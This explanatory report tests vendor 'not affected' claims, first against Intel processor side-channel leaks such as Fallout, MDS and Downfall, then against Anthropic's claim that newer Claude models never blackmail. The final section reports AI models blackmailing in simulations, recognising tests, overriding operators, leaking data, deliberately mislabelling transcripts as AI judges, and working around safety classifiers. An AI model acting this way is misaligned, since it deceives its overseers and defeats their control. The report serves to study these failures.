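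The peer-reviewed November version of *Fallout* (Canella, Genkin and colleagues, 2019) reported a success rate of 50 to 80 per cent when the kernel had made at least ten writes before returning to the program, and 0.05 per cent after a single write. All three chips were vulnerable to the attack with KPTI off, so most of the difference lay in the default settings. In May the researchers had written that the hardware countermeasures "make them more vulnerable", meaning the processors, but in November they wrote that the countermeasures "led to software behavior that is more vulnerable". The later wording is better because it attributes the weakness to the combination of chip and operating system.

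The hardware had also changed. When a program read a page marked as not present from inside a TSX transaction, Coffee Lake Refresh leaked data from the store buffer, while the older chips tested leaked nothing. Canella and colleagues found that this leak occurred only when the page's entry in the address map pointed to an invalid location. Operating systems create such entries to fix Foreshadow, an earlier leak from the first-level cache, so that fix made the new leak possible on Coffee Lake Refresh.

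The researchers suspected that Intel's changes against Meltdown and Foreshadow caused the new behaviour, but they could not confirm it. Not every change made things worse. In the preprint's tests, reading kernel data triggered the leak on the older chips but not on Coffee Lake Refresh. "More vulnerable" fairly describes what a user with default settings faced in early 2019, but not the silicon alone.

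Intel's claim that the chip is immune to Meltdown was true, and the April 2025 table still lists it as "Not Affected". Operating systems relied on that claim to drop a protection designed for Meltdown, which caused trouble because nobody had listed what else the protection did. MDS_NO had a similar effect on Cascade Lake.

The Fallout researchers sent Intel their write-up and a proof of concept on 31 January 2019, more than three months before Intel made its MDS statement on 14 May, the day the embargo ended. Franco and Schneider noticed the conflict at once. In *Another speculative execution exploit affects Intel Core CPUs*, on the news site TechSpot, they set Intel's claim that 9th generation chips were unaffected beside the researchers' warning about Coffee Lake Refresh, and called the information conflicting.

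### Which chip, exactly

Differences in stepping explain most of the conflict. Intel lists 8th and 9th generation Coffee Lake chips at stepping C (hexadecimal for 12) as affected by the store-buffer and load-port leaks. The next stepping, D, has the same internal model number but none of the leaks, and Intel lists it under another code name, Whiskey Lake. The i9-9900K in the Fallout tests was presumably a stepping C chip.

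Intel itself treated that product as one to patch. Its figures for the performance impact of the MDS updates include a test of an i9-9900K from 7 May 2019, a week before the announcement. They appear on the same page where Intel promises hardware protection in "select" 8th and 9th generation processors. "Select" was accurate, and the researchers had tested a chip outside the selection, but owners couldn't learn from that word whether their own machines were protected. The Register reported that "the latest Whiskey Lake and Coffee Lake CPUs" had the protection built in, so anyone who had just bought an i9-9900K could reasonably have assumed it was protected.

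Intel's lists disagree about stepping C. The MDS list marks it as not affected by the fill-buffer leak, but the April 2025 table lists microcode and software fixes for that leak. The later table may simply repeat the remedy that all the MDS leaks share.

The mailing-list exchange about Cascade Lake shows how this vagueness can make it hard for a careful buyer to tell whether a chip has the fix. Linux reported Wang's machine as vulnerable, though its processor was listed as a Xeon Platinum 8268, an ordinary product name, and it had the latest microcode from the Linux distribution Debian. Wang could think of three explanations: the kernel failed to recognise the fix, only some Cascade Lake chips had it, or nobody was sure yet. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, suggested trying a newer kernel or asking Intel for microcode. A newer kernel made no difference, and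 the question remained open until Tony Luck's answer about the preproduction stepping.

Two kernel developers and a cloud company's engineer spent an afternoon establishing something Intel could have made clear by including one more number in its announcement. The software had been right all along because it relied on what the chip reported, not on its name. That approach would have failed on Ice Lake laptop chips, because what they reported was wrong. Checking the stepping wouldn't have helped either, since Intel lists only one for these chips. Whether a chip leaked depended on its microcode. The code name isn't enough to identify the affected chips, since the April 2025 table lists Ice Lake server processors as "Not Affected" by MSBDS.

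A usable claim about these processors would therefore have to name the product, stepping and microcode version. For Coffee Lake Refresh, it would also have to give the operating system's settings, because the same chip resists Fallout's attack on the kernel when KPTI is on but is vulnerable when KPTI is off.

### Three different failures

In Cascade Lake, Intel closed the four leaks it had named, but TAA, which was not among them, remained. Repeating the four known attacks, however carefully, would only have confirmed Intel's claim, so finding TAA required searching for new ones.

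Ice Lake had a fix, but it was not active. This case is the hardest of the three to excuse, because the weakness was on Intel's own list and Intel had held a working Fallout attack since January 2019, months before the oldest microcode in Moghimi's table. The Fallout paper works through the different kinds of failing load one by one, and doing the same on a finished Ice Lake laptop would very likely have found the leak. The original demonstration alone might have missed it, because only certain failing loads trigger it on this chip. Moghimi argues that automated testing of early prototypes would have caught the leak, and that laptop makers could also have checked for it before shipping.

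In Coffee Lake Refresh, the fix for Meltdown worsened a related weakness, Fallout. Intel's claim about Meltdown was correct, and its MDS list correctly marks stepping C as affected, so this kind of failure can happen without a false statement. The chip would have passed a test for Meltdown, and probably also a test for Fallout with KPTI still on, as on the older machines. Finding the problem required testing the new chip for Fallout under the settings customers would use, with KPTI off.

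## How often "not affected" entries for processors have held

Two contradicted claims mean little without a count of the claims that held. Intel publishes enough information to attempt that count. For each processor, it lists the known weaknesses and the kind of protection the chip has against each, and the lists go back to before Cascade Lake went on sale.

### Thirteen entries on two chips

Shilov (2018) printed the earliest list for Cascade Lake that October, in *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*. MDS was not yet public, so the chip's MDS entries date from Intel's statement of May 2019. Cutress printed Intel's list for the Ice Lake laptop chips in August 2019. The latest statuses for Ice Lake come from Intel's *Affected Processors* as of August 2026. Cascade Lake is no longer on that list, so its latest statuses come from Intel's April 2025 version.

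The table includes only entries whose first status was "Hardware" with nothing added. With that status, Intel was telling owners that they needed no update. Intel's current key uses "Not Affected" both for chips that never had a weakness and for chips whose hardware fixes it, so an entry that went from "Hardware" to "Not Affected" counts as unchanged. "MCU" is Intel's abbreviation for a microcode update.

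| Chip | Weakness | First status | Latest status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade Lake | Meltdown | Hardware, 2018 | Not Affected | Held |
| Cascade Lake | L1 Terminal Fault | Hardware, 2018 | Not Affected | Held |
| Cascade Lake | MDS: store buffer, fill buffer, load port (three entries) | Hardware, 2019 | Not Affected | Held, though TAA reached the same buffers |
| Cascade Lake | MDS: uncacheable memory | Hardware, 2019 | No separate column | Held, as above |
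| Ice Lake | Meltdown | Hardware, 2019 | Not Affected | Held |
| Ice Lake | Rogue System Register Read | Hardware, 2019 | Not Affected | Held |
| Ice Lake | L1 Terminal Fault | Hardware, 2019 | Not Affected | Held |
| Ice Lake | MDS: fill buffer, load port (two entries) | Hardware, 2019 | Not Affected | Held |
| Ice Lake | MDS: store buffer | Hardware, 2019 | Hardware + MCU | Contradicted by Moghimi's 2020 finding |
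| Ice Lake | MDS: uncacheable memory | Hardware, 2019 | No separate column | Contradicted by the same finding |

(Rogue System Register Read is a relative of Meltdown that exposes the processor's internal settings.)

Eleven of the thirteen entries held. The other two, both for Ice Lake, come from the same store-buffer leak.

The best news here is that both chips are still listed as "Not Affected" by Meltdown. Intel had promoted this fix most, and customers had good reason to want it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Cascade Lake Xeon Platinum 8280, 8268, and Gold 6230 Review* reported that the existing Meltdown and Spectre patches slowed some enterprise workloads by up to 10 per cent, with larger losses for storage. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023), a survey of the field, judged that weaknesses of the Meltdown type had proved tractable and that designers could now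 avoid them with a fairly small loss of speed.

The entry has held so far, but that does not prove it true. Randal notes that, among the large vendors, only ARM seemed to have formally proved some of its chips free of Meltdown. People can also disagree about what the entry covers. If MDS has the same root cause as Meltdown, as Moghimi holds, then the Meltdown fix stopped one leak and left the cause in place. The fix even made Fallout easier on Coffee Lake Refresh under default settings. Neither point makes the entry false, since nobody in these disputes read kernel memory through the first-level cache of a fixed chip.

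According to Intel's guidance, Cascade Lake's protection against L1 Terminal Fault should also protect it from L1D Eviction Sampling (L1DES). But Intel's consolidated table lists a microcode update against L1DES for both production steppings of Cascade Lake. Either the guidance is too narrow or the table lists an update the chip doesn't need. Neither explanation contradicts the L1 Terminal Fault entry, so the table above counts it as held.

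At least one entry has changed in Intel's favor. Shilov's list had "Firmware" for Rogue System Register Read on Cascade Lake, and the later list has "Not Affected".

The count leaves out one contradicted entry, which lists Ice Lake as not affected by Load Value Injection. Intel made that claim in 2020, when the attack became public, rather than when it launched the chip. Including it would mean including every other entry made after launch, such as those listing Ice Lake as not affected by TAA and several other later leaks.

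### Later leaks with other names

A "not affected" entry can remain correct even if the processor's owner loses data to a related leak. Intel's lists include nine later leaks in which a program obtains leftover data from inside the processor. The years in this table come from the CVE numbers, so some leaks were published later than the year shown.

| Later leak | CVE year | Cascade Lake | Ice Lake laptop chips |
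|---|---|---|---|
| TAA | 2019 | Affected | Not affected |
| L1DES | 2020 | Affected, according to the table | Not affected |
| Vector Register Sampling | 2020 | Affected | Not affected |
| CrossTalk (special register buffer) | 2020 | Not affected | Not affected |
| MMIO Stale Data: partial writes | 2022 | Affected | Affected |
| MMIO Stale Data: shared buffers | 2022 | Not affected | Affected |
| ÆPIC Leak (interrupt controller) | 2022 | Not affected | Affected, through SGX |
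| Downfall | 2022 | Affected | Affected |
| Register File Data Sampling | 2023 | Not affected | Not affected |

Five of the nine affected Cascade Lake and four affected Ice Lake. Some are more similar to MDS than others, as the two best known illustrate.

MMIO Stale Data, from 2022, is very close to MDS. Memory-mapped input and output (MMIO) lets software control a device by reading and writing special memory addresses. OpenBMC's *Processor MMIO Stale Data Vulnerabilities*, a copy of the Linux kernel's guide, explains the partial-write leak. Software sends a device a write of, say, two bytes, which is smaller than the register it is meant for. Some devices wrongly accept more bytes than the software sent, and the extra bytes can be stale data from the core's fill buffers.

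This attack doesn't need discarded work, and the guide says that these are not transient execution attacks, so a hardware fix that acts on failing loads doesn't stop it. The fix had left old data in the fill buffers, and three years later there was another way to extract it. Intel's broad assurance about processors with the MDS_NO bit is therefore wrong for the fill buffers of both chips.

The fix is again to overwrite the buffers, and Linux reuses its MDS code to do this. According to OpenBMC's copy of the guide, processors affected by MDS already have their buffers cleared and need nothing extra, but those affected by neither MDS nor TAA need clearing before a virtual machine with direct access to a device starts running. So once again, chips that Intel had called unaffected needed new protection that older ones already had. The practical danger was smaller than with TAA, since most of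 these attacks require access to device memory, and many systems never give untrusted software that access.

Downfall, which became public in 2023, is less closely related. It is also called Gather Data Sampling, after the "gather" instruction, which collects values scattered across memory into a single register. Moghimi's paper, *Downfall*, describes using this instruction to leak data between programs, virtual machines and the operating system, and to steal encryption keys. It says the attacks "defeat all previous defenses". According to CyberScoop, Intel validated the report quickly and asked for a year's embargo. The fix was a microcode update that could slow down software relying heavily on vector instructions. Moghimi told CyberScoop that the update could not solve the root cause, "which is sharing physical hardware with other processes".

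It is fairer to judge a vendor on leaks of leftover data from the three MDS structures than on all leaks caused by shared hardware. The wider family includes almost every leak in this report, and no "not affected" entry could ever cover it. TAA and the MMIO partial writes clearly belong to the narrower family, while Downfall shares the general cause but not the particular failure that Intel said it had fixed.

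Some later leaks affect neither Cascade Lake nor Ice Lake. One is Register File Data Sampling, which affects several of Intel's small-core designs. Intel says Downfall does not affect its Core lines from Alder Lake onwards.

### Spectre version 2, where the entry never changes

Intel's protection against Spectre version 2 has held up less well than its MDS fix, though the status column doesn't show this. In a Spectre version 2 attack, the attacker trains the processor's branch predictor so that, during speculative execution, the operating system jumps to code it would not otherwise run, and that code leaves a trace of a secret in the cache.

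Newer processors have a hardware defence that ties each prediction to a privilege level, so that what the predictor learned from an ordinary program should not influence the kernel. Intel never presented this defence as complete. The first status for both Cascade Lake and Ice Lake was "Hardware + OS", so these entries are not among the thirteen.

The first bypass, Branch History Injection, came in 2022. The predictor also uses a history of recent branches, and an ordinary program could still influence that history before the kernel ran. VUSec's *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Mitigations Against Cross-Privilege Spectre-v2 Attacks* explains that the attacker's basic tool "is still Spectre v2" and that injecting the history gets it past the new hardware. The published exploit read kernel memory at 160 bytes a second. Intel split the finding into two entries with new CVE numbers and lists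 a software remedy for both on Cascade Lake and Ice Lake.

In 2025, *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, examined timing inside the branch predictor. The predictor records a branch's outcome and privilege level slightly after the branch runs. If the processor switches from a program to the kernel in that gap, the program's prediction can be labelled as the kernel's. The hardware still enforces the boundary between the two, but it relies on the wrong label. Techzine reported that the researchers found the flaw in all Intel processors from the 9th generation onwards, and possibly in some from the 7th.

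Responding to *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Intel said it was "strengthening its Spectre v2 hardware mitigations" with a microcode update, and that the effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation. Intel calls the flaw Indirect Branch Predictor Delayed Updates, and the list's column for it has "MCU" (microcode update) for the Ice Lake laptop chips. The list no longer includes Cascade Lake, so it doesn't show whether that processor is affected, but Cooper Lake, a close relative with the same model number, needs the update.

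The original entry stayed the same in substance throughout. Both chips were first listed with "Hardware + OS" against Spectre version 2 and are now listed with "Hardware + Software", which means the same thing. Intel gave each bypass its own column, which is reasonable because each needs its own patch and administrators have to track them separately. But anyone who measures the reliability of Intel's protections by looking for changed entries will find none here, despite two published attacks on the protection itself.

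Randal expected this kind of problem. Any predictor in the processor can potentially be the starting point of a Spectre attack, so a defence built around one predictor leaves the others exposed. Meltdown depended on a more specific flaw, in which a load's result reached other instructions before the processor had enforced the load's permissions. That probably explains much of Meltdown's better record, so the success rate of Meltdown fixes would be a poor guide to Spectre fixes.

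Intel is still making new claims of this kind. In the August 2026 list, it classifies Panther Lake, sold as Core Ultra Series 3, as "Not Affected" by Branch Privilege Injection.

### What rate the count gives

A simple way to turn a count into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that every claim has the same unknown chance of failing, and that before seeing any evidence we consider all values of that chance equally likely. If k claims out of n have failed, the estimated probability that the next one fails is

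(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the failure rate after adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the counts. The additions keep a tiny sample from giving a rate of 0 or 100 per cent, and they matter less as the sample grows.

| What is counted | Claims (n) | Contradicted (k) | Estimate for the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MDS claim per chip, read broadly | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| For comparison, two failures in twenty | 20 | 2 | 14% |
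| All the entries in the first table | 13 | 2 | 20% |
| The same without uncacheable memory | 11 | 1 | 15% |
| MDS as a single claim per chip, read narrowly | 7 | 1 | 22% |
| MDS as a single claim per chip, read broadly | 7 | 2 | 33% |

The number of failures barely changes from row to row. The estimate ranges from 75 per cent to 15 mostly because the rows include different numbers of successes. The 20 per cent estimate is also imprecise. Even if the thirteen entries were independent, the same assumptions would give a 90 per cent range of about 6 to 39 per cent.

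The entries are not independent. The four MDS entries for each chip rest largely on the same hardware engineering, and a single bit covers all four. Ice Lake's two contradicted entries reflect one mistake, and the entries that held are grouped in the same way. The seven-claim rows make a crude correction by counting MDS as one claim per chip. Seven still overstates the number of independent claims, because Ice Lake's designers presumably carried over much from earlier chips.

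The choice of chips also inflates the rate. Cascade Lake and Ice Lake are in the sample because researchers successfully attacked them and the press reported it, while processors that remain unaffected rarely get such coverage. Intel currently lists eight other Core lines (Tiger Lake, Rocket Lake, Alder Lake, Raptor Lake, Meteor Lake, Lunar Lake, Arrow Lake and Panther Lake) as "Not Affected" by Meltdown, Rogue System Register Read, L1 Terminal Fault and the three MDS leaks that have columns in the list. Including them would add 48 entries with no contradiction and lower the estimate to 3/63, or about 5 per cent.

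That figure makes the entries look too reliable, because an untested entry counts the same as one that has survived testing. Someone counting the same thirteen entries in June 2020 would have found no public contradictions and arrived at 1/15, about 7 per cent. But Ice Lake's store-buffer entry had already been wrong for months, and Intel had Moghimi's report. Researchers have also had the least time to test the newest processors. And because the list shows only current statuses, if Intel had quietly changed an entry to "affected" and then fixed the flaw in a later stepping, the list might not show it.

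Old chips cause a smaller version of the same problem. Intel warns that it may not list or evaluate processors whose servicing has ended, so a wrong entry for one of them can drop off the list without being corrected.

For a single weakness listed as "not affected" on a new Intel chip, a defensible starting guess is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the entry will prove wrong. The guess should be higher if the fix is new and nobody outside Intel has tried to break it. A customer who wants to know whether the processor will leak leftover data at all needs a different number, because about half of the nine later leaks of this kind affected each of the two chips, even though most of the "not affected" entries remained correct.

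## An AI case: the claim that newer Claude models never blackmail

AI developers claim that new models are free of certain problems, much as Intel did with new processors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tests them for agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action that an AI agent takes on its own motive against its instructions. *Teaching Claude why*, a company blog post from May 2026, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, "that is, the models never engage in blackmail". Opus 4, an earlier model, resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

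Like Intel's guidance on the MDS_NO bit, the sentence combines a narrow claim about a score on one test with a much broader claim about what the models do in any situation.

In a footnote to the post, Anthropic reports scores of 0 for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. (Haiku models are smaller and faster than Sonnet and Opus models.) Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly before Haiku 4.5, scored above 0 but well under 1 per cent, which is presumably why the claim starts with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also warns there that the more recent results may be confounded, because those models may have learned from text that describes the test.

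### What the test measures

The test makes a model an agent in a simulated company with fictional people and events, gives it tools such as email, and checks whether it takes a harmful action. In 2025 Anthropic ran the first version on 16 models from several developers, and models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail, corporate espionage or worse. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's announcement of the results, including its statement that it knew of no such case in real use.

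The scenarios have changed since the original study, which covered blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. By October 2025 Anthropic was using blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, and its later training experiments used blackmail, research sabotage and framing. Only blackmail appears in all three sets, so the meaning of a "perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation" is clear for blackmail but less so for other behaviors.

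The fall to zero starts from 96 per cent, which is Opus 4's highest rate, not its average.

### Where the behaviour came from

Anthropic first had to work out why its models resorted to blackmail. One possibility was that its own training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Another was that the behaviour came from pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, and that safety training had failed to remove it.

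Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour the second explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical version of the post. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, with no agentic tool use. The researchers think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI during pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its safety training on a small model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off.

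An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this account. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) that differed only in the text about AI they had learned from. Discussion of misaligned AI made the models less aligned, and extra text that portrayed AI positively made them more aligned. The gain persisted through later training. These models are small by current standards, but the experiment isolates the effect of the text, which studying a finished Claude model could not do.

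### The fix and how Anthropic tested it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept answers in which the model did not take the harmful option. After training on about 10,000 of these answers, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15 per cent of test runs, a surprisingly small drop from 22 per cent.

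Answers to the same kind of scenario worked much better when the model discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. In the earlier answers, it had often just carried on with the task. The model behaved well in both sets, so the added discussion made the difference.

The third set of training data, "difficult advice", hardly resembled the test. It consists of chats in which the AI advises a human user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and must act. The rates below are averages over three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

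| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same approach, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About the same as the larger set |

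Kutasov and colleagues report a result of zero for the advice data in their introduction, but a later comparison implies about 1 per cent. The difference is too small to affect the choice of method, but it matters for a claim of "never" because it shows that "zero" can be a rounded number.

Most of the benefit depended on Claude rewriting each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent.

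Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. A large set of this material cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests on small models, Anthropic checked whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The models that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others throughout that stage.

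These figures come from different models and different mixtures of scenarios, so they don't trace a single decline from 96 per cent to 0. In the table, only the starting rate of 22 per cent is from a model that Anthropic released, Sonnet 4. The other rates are from experimental versions of it. The released models combined several of the methods with other changes to data and rewards. The experiments are good evidence that the methods help, and they plausibly explain the better scores, but they don't show how much of the improvement each method produced.

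### Passing the test without improving elsewhere

Training on scenarios like the test gives poor results and can also make misalignment harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader automated assessment, in which one AI model probes another in many situations. The test-like training lowered the misalignment rate on the test but did not improve results on the broader assessment. The researchers call such methods risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". The model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, with a tenth of the data or less.

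Anthropic used the test-like scenarios to train only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. As the warning would predict, Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did in situations far from its training.

VUSec had similarly accused Intel of fixing the examples rather than the cause. Anthropic did better than Intel because it diagnosed the problem itself, published the diagnosis, and stopped using the test-like scenarios from Opus 4.5 onwards. The later models on its list had at least not practised the test in Anthropic's safety training.

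Haiku 4.5, however, is the first model on that list, and it had practised.

### Two accounts of Haiku 4.5

Anthropic was far more cautious about this score when it released the model. In its *System Card* for Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic declined to publish full results for the agentic misalignment suite.

The reason was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test in all three families of scenarios. Each family consisted of many variations on one situation, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the variations where it made no such remark. The company therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

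Anthropic ran the suite anyway, because a bad result would still have been a warning. The model behaved well at "an almost perfect rate", apart from a handful of cases that Anthropic thought the model might have misunderstood.

By May 2026 the wording had changed from "almost perfect" to "perfect". There are possible innocent explanations. The bad cases may all have come from the murder or framing scenarios, so that the blackmail rate was zero from the start. Anthropic may have decided that misunderstandings shouldn't count, or it may have run a newer version of the test. The published explanations don't settle which is right. A handful of odd cases would matter little to an estimate of risk, but if even one of them was blackmail, the claim that these models never blackmail is false.

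The missing warning is more serious than the missing word "almost". In October 2025 Anthropic would not offer this result as evidence of safety, but seven months later it used the result that way without repeating the reason for its earlier doubts. The footnote in the May post concerns a different problem, that newer models may have read about the test. Haiku 4.5 recognised the scenarios as artificial even though it can't have read about them, because its pretraining ended before Anthropic published them.

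In October, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that evaluation awareness was hiding urgent problems in Haiku 4.5, and it had some grounds for confidence. Haiku 4.5 was less capable than Sonnet 4.5, a similar model that had so far behaved well in use, and a study of Sonnet 4.5's internal workings had been encouraging overall.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic study of those internal workings, describes six versions of the blackmail scenario, each run 30 times on Sonnet 4.5. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals that represented the situation as fake or as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. In most of the altered runs it still declined and gave ethical reasons.

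So Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score was partly due to its recognising the test, but probably not mainly, since 7 per cent is still far below the worst figure for Opus 4. The comparison is rough because the versions of the scenario may differ and interfering with a model's internals can have side effects. The 7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real company. It also isn't a result for any of the six models with perfect scores, although Haiku 4.5 had the same kind of test-like training and voiced suspicion of being tested somewhat more often.

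### An outside repetition

Researchers outside the large AI companies have run a public version of the test on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition and up to five sets of instructions, some stricter and some more permissive. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 0 per cent on blackmail under every set they were tested with, which agrees with Anthropic's figures for three of its six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0 to 1 per cent.

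The test still elicited blackmail from other models. With the standard instructions, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95 per cent. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 did so in 91 per cent, so OpenAI's models also improved greatly from one generation to the next.

The researchers also tested ten of the models in two more scenarios, about leaking confidential documents and letting a person die. Sonnet 4.6 was the only Claude model they reported as clean in all three. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49 per cent of runs and let the person die in 11 per cent. The researchers had at first attributed its clean blackmail score to a lack of ability. For that model, at least, the blackmail score did not indicate how it would behave in the other two scenarios.

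Repeating a vendor's test guards against mistakes and overly favorable scoring, but it can't correct a weakness in the test itself, and the repeated test had the same weakness here. The scenarios were already public when the researchers used them, and Sonnet 4.6 regularly identified the situation as a test or a manipulation before it refused. One reader of the study suggested that this might explain the low rates, and the researchers agreed that the question needed an experiment. The Graz team's negative result on Cascade Lake in May 2019 was also correct, but buyers could learn nothing from it about TAA.

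### A deliberate search for other failures

A more demanding check is to look for harmful behaviour outside the original scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models from six developers. The team included Anthropic staff, and the results are on Anthropic's alignment blog.

The researchers wrote new simulated deployments, searched the records for failures, and measured how often the failures recurred. For the three scenarios in the table, they ran each model 20 times and used GPT-5.5 to classify the outcomes. "Covert sabotage" means the model secretly altered the work while presenting it as legitimate. "Disclosed intervention" means it blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. The last column counts runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without authorization.

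| Model | Covert sabotage | Disclosed intervention | Record tampering | External disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Much of this is favourable to Claude. No Claude model covertly sabotaged the work in 100 runs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20. Claude models also tampered with records less than most others. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13.

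Record tampering is also a different kind of failure. The user in that scenario wanted help hiding financial misconduct, so a model that tampered was complying with the user. Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance and distinguish it from agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motive. Tampering is bad behaviour, but it doesn't count against a claim about agentic misalignment.

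Claude models overrode their operators in 39 of the 100 runs and told the team they had done so. Because people could then have reversed the interventions, they were much less dangerous than sabotage, and some readers will sympathise with the ethical objections behind them. However, the models still acted against instructions when they could have refused instead.

Claude's worst result came from a task in which models judged the behaviour of other models, a job developers increasingly give to AI. The task involved no company or email. Lynch and colleagues gave the judges 18 transcripts with known correct labels, and made 90 calls to each model in each condition. In one condition, the five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 per cent (Opus 4.6) to 86 per cent (Mythos Preview) of calls, compared with 1 to 14 per cent for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

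The error rate depended on what the judge believed the labels were for, although the transcripts and the correct labels stayed the same, so careless reading can't explain the errors. In another condition, Opus 4.8's rate dropped from 74 to 3 per cent and Mythos Preview's from 86 to 17. Lynch and colleagues conclude that the judges were trying to influence what happened afterwards. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the errors to between 7 and 23 per cent, and several judges then declined to give a label, which the team considers acceptable. When the judges had an explicit option to decline, some still chose the wrong label in up to 27 per cent of calls.

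This finding also gives developers that score their models with their own earlier models a specific reason to check the scores by other means. Sonnet 4.5, for example, was the grader in the automated audit for Haiku 4.5's system card. Nothing suggests that it graded dishonestly there, and the mislabelling occurred on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as a general failure rate. They searched for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage case. They chose the transcripts for the judging task with Claude's values in mind and did not search equally hard for subjects that might sway other developers' models. A model may have a low rate only because it was not tested on a version of the scenario that would make it fail. Twenty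 runs are also too few to rank models. The results show that these failures occur in simulations, but not how often they would occur in real work.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 for sabotage of AI research and found none. That fits the summer case studies, in which Claude committed no covert sabotage. The institute cautions that its safety scenarios were still somewhat recognisable as tests, and that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success.

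### Models that came after the claim

Anthropic's list ends with Opus 4.7. The company has since released Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 series. Someone who reads "every Claude model" today may assume that the claim includes them, but a statement from May 2026 cannot be evidence about models released later.

Anthropic's system cards for these successors do compare them on broad measures of alignment. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of these measures, including risky behaviour that the model initiates itself, but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1, released in September, as a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. According to *Claude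 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that release, Anthropic has raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the new model shows signs of misalignment, such as working around safety classifiers, when it is intent on completing a task.

None of this suggests that blackmail has returned. But a newer Claude model can be slightly worse than an older one, so a zero for Opus 4.7 doesn't guarantee a zero for its successors. A broad score can't replace their missing blackmail scores either, because Sonnet 4.5 had a near-perfect blackmail score but did noticeably worse in other areas.

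### Judging the claim

Read narrowly, the claim is that six named models scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test. This is probably true, and outsiders have reproduced the result for three of the six. The evidence is weakest for Haiku 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios and recognised the test so often that Anthropic set the results aside. The later models did not have that training, but their training data may have included descriptions of the test. No finite number of test runs can show that a model will never blackmail.

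The claim can be read slightly more broadly, to mean that these models would not blackmail anyone in any situation. No published result contradicts that for the six models, but the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to doubt it. Sonnet 4.5 scored zero but showed a tendency to blackmail once it no longer identified the situation as a test.

The broadest reading of the claim, that newer Claude models do not take harmful action of their own accord, is false, at least in simulations. Four of the six models on Anthropic's list overrode their operators in the summer case studies, and four of the six gave transcripts the wrong labels in the judging task.

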